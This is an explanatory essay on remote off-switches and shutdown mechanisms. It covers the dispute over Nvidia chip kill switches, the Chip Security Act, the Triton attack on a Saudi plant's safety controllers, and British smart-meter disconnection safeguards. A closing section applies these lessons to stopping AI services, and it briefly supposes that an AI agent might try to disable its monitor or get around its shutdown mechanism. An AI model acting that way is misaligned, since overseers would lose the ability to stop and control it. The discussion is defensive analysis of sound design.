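In the summer of 2025, after the United States lifted its export restrictions on Nvidia's H20 AI chip, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned the company to explain whether the chip had hidden access points, according to *Nvidia Firmly Denies Any Secret Backdoors or Kill Switches in Its GPUs* (Kicevski, 2025). On 6 August, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (MLex, 2025) reported that David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, had since repeated the company's denial in a blog post.

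Nvidia's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also addressed the American politicians and commentators who want such controls. Reber wrote that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that a built-in switch would create a single point of failure that hackers could exploit in chips that run CT scanners and air-traffic radar. He compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

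The car comparison is fair, if anything too mild for a stop-by-default chip, which would be like a car that needs the dealer's permission every week. The CT scanner is a weaker example because Aarne, Fist and Withers want these mechanisms mainly on specialised data-centre chips, though a hospital might still depend on a data centre for other work.

Reber is right that a single signing key is a single point of failure. Petrie's thousands of security blocks don't solve this, since they could all rely on the same key. Requiring a quorum of key holders would solve it at least partly. "A gift to hackers" is only half right, because stealing the key would let a hacker run chips without permission, which anyone with a chip can do today. By destroying the key or taking the issuer offline, however, a hacker could shut down computers all over the world, which nobody can do with today's chips.

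Nvidia also cites the Clipper chip. As in the dispute over the AI Kill Switch Act, the chip is better evidence that owners might evade an off-switch than that outsiders would take control of one.

Researchers had answered part of Nvidia's case before the company made it. The post describes kill switches as secret back doors or controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent. Aarne, Fist and Withers had written in January 2024 that governing chips did not require secret monitoring or insecure back doors. Eight months before the post, CNAS (2024) had acknowledged that hardware controls could be good or bad. It cited Apple's Secure Enclave as a good example, a module that helps deter theft by allowing only legitimate operating systems on an iPhone. It also cited an infamous National Security Agency design as a bad example.

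These replies address secrecy better than control. An iPhone's owner benefits from the Secure Enclave because it makes the phone less useful to a thief. A data centre that bought its chips legally gains little from a licence that somebody else can refuse to renew, even if the contract explains this arrangement clearly. Ansari considers the main objection political, not technical, because remote disabling would let a few chip-producing countries, above all the United States, switch off equipment that other countries had paid for.

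Nvidia's denial may not reassure a Chinese buyer for long, even if it is true. A customer cannot easily check billions of transistors for a hidden circuit, and a firmware update could add a licence requirement to a chip sold without one. Aarne, Fist and Withers recommended early firmware licences for chips going to places with a high risk of smuggling, and a security module that blocks chips with outdated firmware, so that buyers could not avoid the change by skipping the update. This explains why a foreign government might worry about a switch in the H20, though it is not evidence that the chip has one.

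### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the main bill in Congress on security features for AI chips, is meant to detect whether smugglers have diverted exported chips. It would not require an off-switch. The bill was introduced in the House in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 26 March 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Congressional Budget Office estimates that carrying out the bill would cost about $12 million by 2031.

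*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text of the bill. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the commerce secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported advanced chips. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip, as far as is practicable with existing techniques. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the customer's site. Companies would have to tell the Commerce Department when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was where it should be, or when there were signs of tampering.

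The committee's version of the bill does not strictly require location tracking either, because the department could accept inspections instead. The original version did require it, according to the summary in AGORA's *Chip Security Act* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation. Rehman, a blogger who wants faster and stricter rules, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company could move incriminating evidence off the site before the auditors arrived.

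The clause closest to an off-switch concerns "enhanced" mechanisms, which the secretary would have two years to assess and could then require within another two. A future secretary might argue that operating licences qualify. U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the version Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding to the annual defence bill in June, makes that argument harder. It directs the initial assessment at ways of verifying diversion, and although a licence can stop a diverted chip, it does not by itself show where the chip is.

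A location check times how long a chip takes to answer a server at a known place. The server sends a coded challenge, and the chip signs a reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds must come from no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be congested. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could run the checks for less than $1 million over several years.

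In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview with MIT Technology Review. The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Even if Foster's account is right, it concerns tracking chips, not disabling them.

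A location check would become an off-switch with a small addition that Ansari describes as "region locking", in which a chip stops working if nobody can verify its location. A broken connection would then disable the chips of honest customers as well as smugglers. The committee's text, as Rehman quotes it, requires only a report when verification fails.

The bill's prospects improved in December. On the 3rd, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the text a senior House Republican released on the 8th includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it that week.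 They write that the requirements are meant to combat smuggling, and they don't mention an off-switch. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported that China had already condemned the plan to add the chip measures in July, calling them a threat to global supply chains.

Tracking could still be a step towards an off-switch. The committee's version would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every advanced chip exported from the United States. Anyone issuing operating licences would need a similar record to know which chips to refuse, and would have to protect it as carefully as the signing key.

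## Emergency shutdown in industrial plants and the 2017 Triton attack

Refineries and chemical plants have long used shutdown systems that stop the process when a signal is lost. An AI chip that halts when its permission lapses would work similarly, but nobody has yet built one. In a plant, an electrical signal typically holds a shutdown valve open. If the cable breaks or the power fails, a spring closes the valve and the process stops. According to Perez, this is the dominant practice in the industry, although the standards do not require it. In 2017 intruders took over part of a Saudi plant's shutdown system and were discovered because it stopped the process by default.

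### A second system that only stops things

A plant's ordinary controls constantly adjust pumps, heaters and valves to keep temperatures and pressures where the operators want them. The shutdown system, which engineers call a safety instrumented system, consists of sensors, a controller and shutdown valves. It acts only when a reading crosses a preset limit, and the controller then closes the valves without waiting for anyone's approval. The system is one of several layers of protection. An operator should already have responded to an alarm before it acts, and if the shutdown fails, relief valves and physical containment may still limit the damage.

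The main standards are IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511, which applies to process plants. The 61508 Association (2017), an industry group, lists reducing common-cause and systematic failures first among the reasons for keeping the shutdown system separate from the ordinary controls. If one computer ran both a furnace's heating and its emergency shutdown, a crash that let the furnace overheat would also disable the shutdown, which is a common-cause failure. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in design or programming that is present in every copy of the equipment.

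HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, also recommends different kinds of technology, independent power and other utilities, independent maintenance and testing, and physical separation. A relief valve is an example of a different technology because it opens under pressure without a computer.

People can also stop a plant, but the law restricts who may do so more than it does for escalators. American federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". Other employees have only a right to refuse work that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them. Perez reports that California went further after a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond. Its refinery standard requires employers to guarantee that every employee may recommend a shutdown and that the operator in charge of the unit may order one. Some regulators can also order an operation to stop, but they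 depend on the plant's staff and equipment to do it safely.

### Why a plant cannot just switch off

An abrupt halt can release the heat, pressure and reactive chemicals that a running plant keeps under control. If somebody cuts all the electricity to a reactor whose contents give off heat as they react, the cooling pumps stop while the reaction continues, and the rising temperature speeds it up. A safer sequence shuts off the feed first, keeps the cooling running until the reaction has died down, and stops the pumps last. Even when a federal court halts a workplace because of imminent danger, American law lets the people needed to shut it down "in a safe and orderly manner" stay.

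The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 sorts stops into categories:

- category 0 removes the power immediately;
- category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes the power;
- category 2 brings it to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

Cutting the power immediately is not always the fastest way to make a machine safe. On a heavy saw, a category 0 stop, which does this, may leave the blade spinning freely for some time. A category 1 stop can use the motor to brake the blade before cutting the power.

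### Voting sensors and voting processors

A needless shutdown is dangerous as well as costly, so designers don't want one faulty sensor to cause it. Suppose a reactor has a pressure limit of 40 bar and three sensors, which read 31, 32 and 47. If any one sensor could trigger a shutdown, the plant would stop. Under two-of-three voting, it keeps running and someone checks the third sensor. If the sensors read 44, 47 and 12 instead, the plant stops even though one of them has failed. With only two sensors, a single faulty one could cause a false stop if either can trigger a shutdown, or block a needed stop if both must agree.

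Safety controllers can also use voting. The Triconex controller, made by the French company Schneider Electric, has three processors that run the same program. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by the industrial-security company Dragos, explains that the processors vote on the result in every cycle. If one disagrees with the other two, the controller takes it out of service. A stray electrical pulse that corrupts one processor therefore does not cause a wrong decision.

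Voting at one stage of a shutdown system does not prevent failures at other stages. If three voting processors as a group fail in 0.5% of emergencies but send their signal to a single valve that sticks in 5%, the plant fails to shut down in about 5.5% of emergencies.

### Failures that hit every copy

The table in the opening section assumed that switches fail independently. Now suppose that each of three switches still fails 5% of the time, but that one tenth of those failures have a cause that disables all three together. Engineers call this share the beta factor, β. With p as each switch's chance of failure, the chance of a missed stop is approximately:

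- βp + [(1 − β)p]³ if any one of the three can stop the system;
- βp + 3[(1 − β)p]² if two of the three must agree.

The first term, βp, is the shared failure, and here it comes to 0.5%. The second term covers switches that happen to fail separately.

| Arrangement | Missed stops if all failures are independent | Missed stops if one tenth are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.0125% | 0.51% |
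| Two of three | 0.725% | 1.1% |

Failures that affect all the switches at once make missed stops about 40 times more common in the any-one arrangement, which is then only ten times better than a single switch. The two-of-three arrangement loses less of its advantage over a single switch because that advantage was smaller to begin with. Shared failures have a larger effect on its false stops. If each switch has a 1% chance of a false signal and a tenth of those signals are shared, the chance of a needless shutdown rises from 0.03% to about 0.12%.

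IEC 61508 grades shutdown functions by how often they fail when needed. Level 1 allows a failure rate of 1% to 10%, level 2 allows 0.1% to 1%, and level 3 allows 0.01% to 0.1%. On these figures alone, the shared failures would move the any-one arrangement from level 3 to level 2 and the two-of-three arrangement from level 2 to level 1.

Adding more copies of the same switch barely helps. If any one switch can stop the system, adding a fourth would reduce missed stops only from 0.51% to 0.50%, because the failures shared by the other three would disable it too. Keeping three switches and halving the share of failures common to them all would reduce missed stops to 0.26%. A designer who can afford only one improvement should usually make the switches more different from one another.

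Copies of one product share its flaws. If a programming error makes one processor misread a certain signal, two more processors with the same program will misread it too, so a vote among the three won't catch the error. One technician may also miscalibrate all three sensors. HSE tells its inspectors to look for periodic tests that reveal hidden dangerous faults, and for control over who can change the software. Tests help less with a shared design flaw, because a test that misses it in one copy will probably miss it in the others.

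### Two shutdowns at Petro Rabigh

Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), which the US Energy Department funded, reconstructs the attack on Petro Rabigh, a large Saudi refinery and petrochemical complex on the Red Sea. By May 2017 intruders had entered the company's office network through a poorly configured firewall. They used stolen administrator passwords to reach the network that ran the plant, and then the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers.

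The attackers then installed malware now known as Triton, or Trisis, on Triconex controllers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the US indictment says the malware's makers wanted the safety system to act unsafely while seeming to work normally. The malware was meant to prevent a necessary shutdown, but it caused two unnecessary ones instead.

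The first shutdown came on 2 June, when one controller tripped and operations stopped. According to Dark Reading's account of the indictment, the intruders had put an early version of Triton on a device connected to sulphur recovery and burner management, and the safety controls caught the code within minutes. Schneider Electric's specialists tested the controller on site and then in their laboratory, found nothing very unusual, and blamed a mechanical fault. The plant restarted after a week while the intruders were still inside its networks.

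At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, six controllers started a shutdown. E&E News, which reconstructed the events from interviews and unpublished documents, reports that the engineers on duty saw nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. This time investigators looked further and found Triton. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the shutdown to bugs in the malware, which the controllers detected as an anomaly.

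The second stoppage lasted ten days, and Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue at about $938,000. That is surprisingly little for what the laboratory describes as a complete shutdown, because E&E News says the company sold more than $9 billion of products a year, or about $250 million every ten days. The figure is more plausible if only part of the complex went offline, as E&E News reports.

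It is hard to know how close the plant came to disaster. According to E&E News' sources, Julian Gutmanis led the investigation for Saudi Aramco, one of the plant's owners. He described a worst case of toxic hydrogen sulphide and explosions. Dragos cautioned in 2017 that causing physical damage would take detailed knowledge of the plant, and that other layers of protection would probably prevent the worst. It considered a forced shutdown the easier and more likely use of such malware. E&E News' sources thought the intruders had not meant to trigger anything in August and were keeping their access for later.

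### Why three processors didn't stop one intruder

Under two-of-three voting, someone who wants to block a stop normally has to disable two processors. At Petro Rabigh, the intruders could reach all three through the programming workstation, so they did not have to attack each one separately. If every processor runs the same altered program, their outputs match and voting does not filter out the intruder's changes. For this kind of attack, β is effectively 1, so three processors give no more protection than one.

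The redundant processors helped detect the malware. Idaho National Laboratory says the August shutdown began after a check comparing the program code on these processors failed. The check caught a faulty alteration, but without its bugs the malware might have passed and remained in place until the plant needed to stop.

It also mattered that the controllers responded to the failed check by stopping the plant. If they had been set to keep running and record an error, a busy engineer might have read the record weeks later, or never. Stopping the plant cost money but forced people to look for the cause, although in June they reached the wrong conclusion. Analysts told E&E News that Schneider Electric had missed an opportunity to find the intruders. Idaho National Laboratory counts 14 signs that staff had a good chance of noticing beforehand, although such signs are much easier to recognise in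 hindsight.

Failure rates also don't predict attacks well, because an intruder can choose the moment. Suppose a plant has a dangerous upset once in ten years and its shutdown system fails 0.5% of the time. If the two are unrelated, they coincide about once in 2,000 years. An intruder who has taken over the ordinary controls and the shutdown system can cause the upset and the failure together on any day. According to a US government analysis quoted by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a degraded safety system will not disrupt a process that is running normally, but could be "very damaging when combined with malware" that also attacks the process. At Petro Rabigh, investigators took the intruders' access to the safety system as a sign that they had also breached the ordinary controls.

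### The key and the network

The most effective protection was a physical key switch on each controller. With the key turned to "run", a controller does not accept changes to its program. The key cannot be turned over the internet, so this safeguard did not share the weaknesses of the passwords and firewalls. It failed where staff had left the key in "program" mode, perhaps to avoid walking to the cabinet for each change, and the intruders could overwrite only those controllers.

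The FBI recommends managing and auditing the keys, locking the cabinets and showing operators an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode. The alarm is cheap and would have given Petro Rabigh's staff a reason to ask why several controllers were accepting changes during normal operation. EEMUA's *Application of IEC 61511 to safety instrumented systems in the process industries* (2025), an industry guide, has a section on change control and configuration management, where a rule about the keys would fit.

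Dragos explains that plants connect their safety systems to other networks because sharing a network saves wiring and support costs and lets operators see the safety sensors' readings on their ordinary screens. But an intruder who gets into that network can attack the safety controllers directly. A read-only firewall lets readings out and blocks commands, as long as the firewall has no weakness. A one-way link gives stronger protection. A separate network is the most secure, but then the ordinary controls cannot use the safety sensors' data.

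The FBI says that safety systems should always be on isolated networks, with one-way gateways for any data that others need. *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors*, an advisory from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and two partners, also recommends one-way links wherever possible and says that plants should not let vendors connect their own devices to the control network. These rules slow maintenance, because an engineer has to travel to the plant instead of logging in. The delay is acceptable for a safety program, which should need changing much less often than the ordinary controls.

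Removing the intruders was also difficult. When the security team changed passwords and began sending login codes by text message, the intruders changed phone numbers in the company's contact lists so that they received the codes. If a stop order is to be confirmed by calling back a known number, that number has to come from a list that an intruder in the recipient's network cannot edit. After the August shutdown, the intruders also broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded, so recovery plans need protection as well.

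### Sanctions and charges

Investigators at first considered Iran, whose hackers had also probed Petro Rabigh's network. In October 2018 the security company FireEye linked the intrusion to a Russian state research institute, the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics. The US Treasury sanctioned the institute on 23 October 2020, as RFE/RL's *U.S. Sanctions Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware That Targets Industrial Systems* (2020) reported. The Treasury acted under the section of a 2017 sanctions law that deals with undermining cybersecurity on behalf of the Russian government, according to the law firm Willkie's summary, *OFAC designates Russian institution responsible for Triton malware cyberattacks* (2020).

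In March 2022 the Justice Department published an indictment charging Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, with conspiring to damage an energy facility, attempting to damage one, and conspiring to commit computer fraud. It also alleges that in 2018 he and others researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to hack the company that owned them. The Treasury then sanctioned Gladkikh and the institute's director and deputy director, according to CyberScoop's *Treasury sanctions Russian research center blamed for Trisis malware*.

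Operators can't count on the threat of punishment to protect a shutdown system. The first sanctions came more than three years after the Triton attack, and the public charges more than four and a half years after it. In March 2022, the FBI said the group behind the attack was still targeting energy companies around the world. Schneider Electric had released a corrected version of the controller in June 2018, but older versions were still in use.

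### What carries over to AI services

AI shutdown methods can also share a point of failure. A company might be able to halt an agent by blocking the model, withdrawing the agent's passwords or shutting down its server, but if staff do all three through one administrator account, anyone who takes over that account can disable all three. A fourth method behind the same login would add almost no protection, so the company would gain much more from a switch at another firm with its own staff and login, even if that switch were slower.

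The principle of separation also applies to AI agents. The accounts an agent uses for ordinary work should have no access to the controls that can stop it. This is especially important when an agent helps run a physical plant. The agent may need to read the safety sensors, but a one-way link can provide the readings without letting it change the shutdown limits. The program that stops an AI service could also have an equivalent of the key switch, so that only someone physically present can change the program.

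Operators of AI systems could also learn from the June restart. If an agent halts for no obvious reason, the cause may be a harmless bug, a forged order or a clumsy attempt to disable its monitor. An immediate restart restores the service but may leave an intruder in place. Investigating first reduces that risk, but a hospital without a backup could not wait ten days.

The voting itself is harder to copy for AI systems. Three pressure sensors measure the same quantity, and engineers know from the chemistry what pressure is dangerous, but no instrument measures whether an agent is pursuing the wrong goal. A company could have three AI monitors vote on an agent's behaviour, but similar models may miss the same problems. There is also no long record of failures from which to estimate β. And an AI system might search for a way around its shutdown mechanism, which a chemical reaction does not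 do.

Attacks on AI services may also spread more easily than attacks on industrial plants. Dragos thought reusing Triton against another plant would take substantial work because every plant configures its safety system differently. But thousands of customers may use one AI model through the same software, so a method of disabling its stop controls could work against all of them at once.

An automatic plant shutdown also has a simpler path to protect, because the sensors, controller and valves are all on site and the shutdown can start without an outside message. An AI system may have to stop on a warning or order from outside, which an attacker can forge.

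## Remote off-switches in electricity meters and solar inverters

A smart electricity meter records a household's use every half hour and reports it over a network. Unlike a refinery's shutdown system, it has a switch that can cut off the supply on a command from outside. The European Parliament passed a law in 2009 requiring member states to introduce such meters, and Britain planned to install almost 30 million.

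Energy companies wanted the switch mainly for customers who had fallen behind with their bills. European companies could not simply cut them off, so they moved them to prepayment meters, which supply only electricity the customer has already bought. This could take a court order and a visit to the home, whereas a company could switch a smart meter to prepayment remotely.

### Why a mass disconnection would be a strategic attack

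In *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), the Cambridge computer scientists Anderson and Fuloria warned that the remote off-switch in smart meters gave attackers a new way to cut off a whole country's electricity. They called this the cyber equivalent of a nuclear strike, because nearly everything else stops soon after electricity does. When central Auckland lost power for six weeks in the 1990s, 60,000 of the district's 74,000 employees had to work somewhere else. Before smart meters, an attacker who wanted to cause a blackout had to hit power stations, transformers or transmission lines, which utilities were increasingly able to defend.

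In one worst-case scenario, an attacker takes over the computer that controls every meter and orders all of them to disconnect. The attacker then changes the meters' cryptographic keys, so the utility can't switch them back on. Electricians would have to bypass the meters by hand, one home at a time. If 10,000 electricians each bypassed 20 meters a day, reconnecting 20 million homes would take 100 days. Some people would die from cold, medical equipment failure, or electrocution while attempting the repair.

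Anderson and Fuloria thought a hostile state might do this during a crisis. A criminal or a disgruntled former employee could switch off a few meters and demand a ransom for leaving the rest alone.

### Delays, shared keys and a red button

Their simplest safeguard was for the meter to tell the household about a planned move to prepayment and then wait, say, fourteen days before making it. An attack that used the prepayment command would become obvious long before anybody lost power. A red button on the meter could also release another 20 kilowatt-hours or so, which would last a typical British home two or three days. They rejected an unlimited emergency "on" switch because people who had not paid would use it too.

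A notice period does not help with commands meant for sudden shortages. Anderson and Fuloria wanted utilities to raise the price in a shortage instead of cutting homes off, for instance from 15p to 150p per kilowatt-hour for two hours. Households with batteries would switch to them, and the utility would have much less need for an instant off-switch.

Recovering from a stolen key was harder. Suppose every meter recognised the keys of all six big British suppliers. If hackers stole one supplier's key, its customers could sign up with another company, which would use its own key to take over their meters. But a thief with any one of the six keys could take over every meter. Anderson and Fuloria therefore suggested that a takeover should require two companies, or a company and the regulator, and that the regulator's equipment should normally allow only a few thousand takeovers a day.

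That limit would also slow a rescue. At 3,000 takeovers a day, moving the four million customers in their example would take more than three and a half years, so the regulator would need a safe way to lift the limit in an emergency.

They also proposed backup keys that stay offline, perhaps in a bank vault, and wanted the designers to publish their plans for outside experts to examine. British officials, by contrast, had shut even the meter makers' technical staff out of the meetings that settled the specification, according to the paper.

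### How a disconnection reaches a British meter

GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, helped design the country's metering system. IBTimes UK's *GCHQ steps in to combat hackers attempting to crash UK power grid* described this as a late intervention, after the agency found that the meters relied on a single encryption code. But the energy department told MPs that it had worked with GCHQ since "the very early design stage". Ian Levy, GCHQ's technical director, said that anyone could black out 100 houses "with just a hammer", so he was not worried about small outages.

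The designers therefore concentrated on attacks that could spread. They wanted no single compromise to have a significant impact (Pourmirza, 2017, *How concerned should I be about my smart meter security?*). GCHQ accepted that "no system is completely secure" but claimed the best balance between security and business needs, as quoted in Techdirt's *UK Government Says Smart Meters Can Definitely Be Trusted Because GCHQ Designed* (2016). Techdirt was unimpressed because Parliament was then giving GCHQ legal powers to hack into equipment.

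Messages between suppliers and household meters normally pass through one central company, the Data Communications Company or DCC. It works under a government licence, and Ofgem's *Smart Meter Communication Licence DCC2* (2026) names DCC 2 Ltd as a licensee. Smart Energy Code Company's *Service Request Processing Document*, part of the industry's binding rulebook, sets out how it must handle "critical" commands, which include cutting off a home's supply:

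1. The supplier sends the DCC a request, signed with a key that it uses only for messages to the DCC.
2. The DCC checks the signature and whether the supplier may send this kind of request. It translates the request into the meter's own format and sends the translation back.
3. The supplier checks that the translation matches its request. It then signs the translation with a different key, whose signatures the meter recognises, and returns it.
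4. The DCC checks the message again and counts how many of the same type the supplier has sent. It holds back any above a set limit.
5. The DCC adds an authentication code, which proves that the command came through its system, and sends the command to the meter.
6. The meter checks the supplier's signature and the DCC's code, and cuts off the supply only if both are valid. Its response goes back through the DCC to the supplier.

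The third step protects households from the DCC. If hackers inside the DCC turned a request for a meter reading into a disconnection command, the supplier would notice that the translation did not match its request. The last step gives the supplier confirmation, which most AI shutdown laws leave out.

A disconnection therefore needs the consent of two organisations, which makes it harder to force and easier to block. That suits a meter, because a wrongful disconnection leaves a household without power, while a missed one usually means the supplier isn't paid for some electricity. However, the DCC checks only that the command is genuine, properly formed and within the limit, not whether the household should lose its supply.

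### What a thief could do with one key

The supplier must keep its two signing keys separate, according to Smart Energy Code Company's *SEC Modification Proposal, SECMP0104, DCC CR4112*. A third key signs the files that set the supplier's limits.

| Stolen key | What the thief could attempt | Why homes would stay connected |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's key for messages to the DCC | Send requests and less sensitive commands in the supplier's name | A disconnection would lack the signature that the meter requires |
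| Supplier's key for commands to meters | Sign a valid disconnection | The DCC would reject the message that carried it |
| DCC's key for authentication codes | Make a command look as if it came through the DCC | The command would lack the supplier's signature |
| Supplier's key for limit files | Ask the DCC to raise a limit or release commands it has held back | The thief would have no disconnections to send |

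The separation is weaker than the table suggests, because the supplier holds three of the four keys. An intruder who spent months in the supplier's network, as the Triton group did at Petro Rabigh, might collect all three. The DCC would then receive properly signed disconnection commands from a real supplier, and only the unusual number of commands would look suspicious.

The intruder might also try the spreading attack that Anderson and Fuloria described, reaching other suppliers' customers by pretending that they had switched to the hacked company. Under the British rules, a separate party handles every change of supplier. It checks the industry's register of who supplies each home before signing the command that gives the new supplier control. It also applies its own limit on the number of these commands, and the DCC repeats most of the checks afterwards. To take over millions of meters,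 the intruder would have to falsify the register as well.

### Limits on bulk commands

Each supplier sets a limit on the number of critical commands of each type over a period of one minute to 30 days. Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection Procedures* requires the DCC to compare these limits with its own guidance. If a limit looks wrong, the DCC telephones a senior officer at the supplier, using contact details it already holds. The DCC also applies limits to the combined total from all suppliers, according to Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection*.

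Suppose a supplier with four million customers limits disconnections to 2,000 a day and has made 500 when an intruder orders the remaining customers disconnected. Another 1,500 homes lose power, and the DCC quarantines the other commands. The limit doesn't help those homes, but if each was using one kilowatt, the grid loses 1.5 megawatts of demand instead of about 4,000.

For years, a supplier that forgot to set a limit for a critical command could send any number of them, as Smart DCC's *Anomaly Detection Threshold (ADT) June 2023 Release user guidelines* (2023) explains. Since June 2023 a missing limit has counted as zero, so the DCC quarantines even the first command. A supplier can still set a limit too high to be useful. The sample entries in the same guide use 999,999, enough to cut off a medium-sized supplier's customers in a day, although the DCC's telephone check or its own limits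 might prevent that.

Another weakness is that the supplier decides what happens to commands that exceed its own limits. It sends the DCC a signed file marking each command "Release" or "Delete", and the DCC has 24 hours to act. An intruder with the file-signing key could try to release the whole batch. The supplier's staff should have received alerts by then, but at Petro Rabigh the intruders had changed the phone numbers that such messages went to. If a batch exceeds one of the DCC's limits instead, the DCC investigates and can insist that the supplier delete it.

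An attacker could also use the limits to block genuine commands. Sending 2,000 needless disconnections in the morning would push the supplier's own disconnections into quarantine for the rest of the day.

### Attacks and abuses that need no stolen key

*When Smart Meters get Hacked*, by the wireless-technology consultant Nick Hunn, describes a way around all these signatures. A rogue programmer at a meter manufacturer could add a few lines to the meter's software that cut off the supply on a chosen winter evening and disable the connection to the utility. Hunn thought a competent programmer could write the code in about ten minutes. Hunn expected three manufacturers to supply most of Britain's meters, so one programmer might reach millions of homes.

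Under the rules, a supplier must check the manufacturer's signature on an update, and both the supplier and the DCC must check that the update matches an approved version. Smart Energy Code Company says independent laboratories test the equipment before it goes on the approved list. These checks would catch an outsider who altered an update on its way to the meter. But an update written by the manufacturer's own programmer would carry a genuine signature, so the checks would miss the hidden lines unless the laboratory happened to find them.

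Using a mix of meters and software limits this kind of failure better than requiring another signature would. Anderson and Fuloria noted that three makes of meter and six suppliers' applications would give eighteen combinations, so one faulty program might leave most homes unaffected. They were therefore wary of standards that would make every meter alike.

No attacker is publicly known to have caused a mass disconnection through the British system, but ordinary faults are better documented. The National Audit Office reported in 2023 that about three million smart meters, or 9% of the total, were not working properly. A shutdown channel this unreliable would fail to deliver many shutdown commands. A home's meters communicate with the supplier through a communications hub, according to NCSC's *CPA Security Characteristic Smart Metering Communications Hub* (2026), so a broken hub can also stop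 a command from arriving.

The DCC planned to start using household broadband in 2026 to connect homes that the normal wireless network can't reach, according to ISPreview's *Energy Smart Meters May Soon Link via UK Home Broadband Connectivity* (2025). Someone who hacked the router could block a command but not forge one, because the meter would still require both organisations' approval.

Suppliers who held the keys lawfully caused more harm than any known thief. In February 2023 Ofgem, the energy regulator, told suppliers to stop forcing customers onto prepayment after *The Times* reported that agents for British Gas had broken into vulnerable people's homes to fit the meters. Suppliers had also been switching smart meters to prepayment remotely, and some customers then ran out of credit. The commands to switch could pass every cryptographic check. A code of practice that April required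 suppliers to try to contact a customer at least ten times and visit the home before a forced switch. That requirement is much closer to Anderson and Fuloria's notice period than anything in the signing rules.

### Solar inverters with one controller

A solar inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that homes and the grid use. Many inverters connect to their manufacturer's servers so owners can check the panels' output on a phone and the manufacturer can send updates. The manufacturer can often use the same connection to change an inverter's settings or switch it off. It usually doesn't need anyone else to sign its commands, and no outside company counts how many it sends.

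In November 2024, owners in the United States and elsewhere found that inverters made by the Chinese company Deye had stopped working. The screens displayed a message that the owner could not use the product in that country. Sol-Ark, which held the right to sell Deye's inverters in the United States, got into a commercial dispute with Deye over the shutdowns, which Deye attributed to an automatic authorisation check. Reuters could not establish how many inverters had stopped or whether the loss had affected any grid.

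The incident showed that a manufacturer can build equipment that it can still disable after people abroad have bought and installed it, but it did not show that anyone had planned to damage an electricity supply.

The evidence about hidden equipment is weaker. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had taken apart Chinese inverters and batteries and found communication devices, including cellular radios, that the product documents did not list. The report relied on two unnamed people and did not identify the manufacturers or say how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined. Hidden radios are worth looking for because they would let somebody bypass the owner's firewall. The report did not show that anyone had used these radios to switch anything off.

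In an April 2025 study for SolarPower Europe, an industry association, the consultancy DNV estimated how much harm a deliberate shutdown could do. It found that an attacker who controlled 3 gigawatts of generation could seriously affect the European grid, and that more than a dozen manufacturers each controlled considerably more. The European Solar Manufacturing Council, whose members compete with Chinese firms, drew on the study to say that Huawei and Sungrow alone had remote access to 168 gigawatts.

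Three gigawatts is less than 2% of 168 gigawatts. In practice, an attacker would need a larger share of the inverters, because panels rarely produce their full output and some inverters are offline. Even on a dull day when panels produced a tenth of their maximum, 18% of the inverters would be enough, but at night the attack would achieve nothing. These are estimates of what an attacker could do with the manufacturers' access, and neither company has used it this way.

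Hackers have already attacked small generators by another route. NESO, which runs Britain's electricity system, cites a December 2025 attack in Poland as a warning. According to Poland's cyber-emergency team, the intruders damaged control equipment at about 30 wind and solar farms, which lost contact with the network operator but kept generating. If the operator had needed to turn them down that day, it could not have done so remotely. The risk was therefore a missed shutdown, whereas most people had feared that inverters would be shut down when they should keep running.

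Governments have responded mainly by restricting who may control the equipment remotely. In November 2024, Lithuania passed a law that prohibits companies based in countries it considers a threat, including China, from remotely controlling solar, wind and storage sites above 100 kilowatts. Owners can keep Chinese inverters if they prevent the manufacturer from controlling them remotely. The law does not cover ordinary rooftop systems, although 300,000 of them at 10 kilowatts each would total 3 gigawatts.

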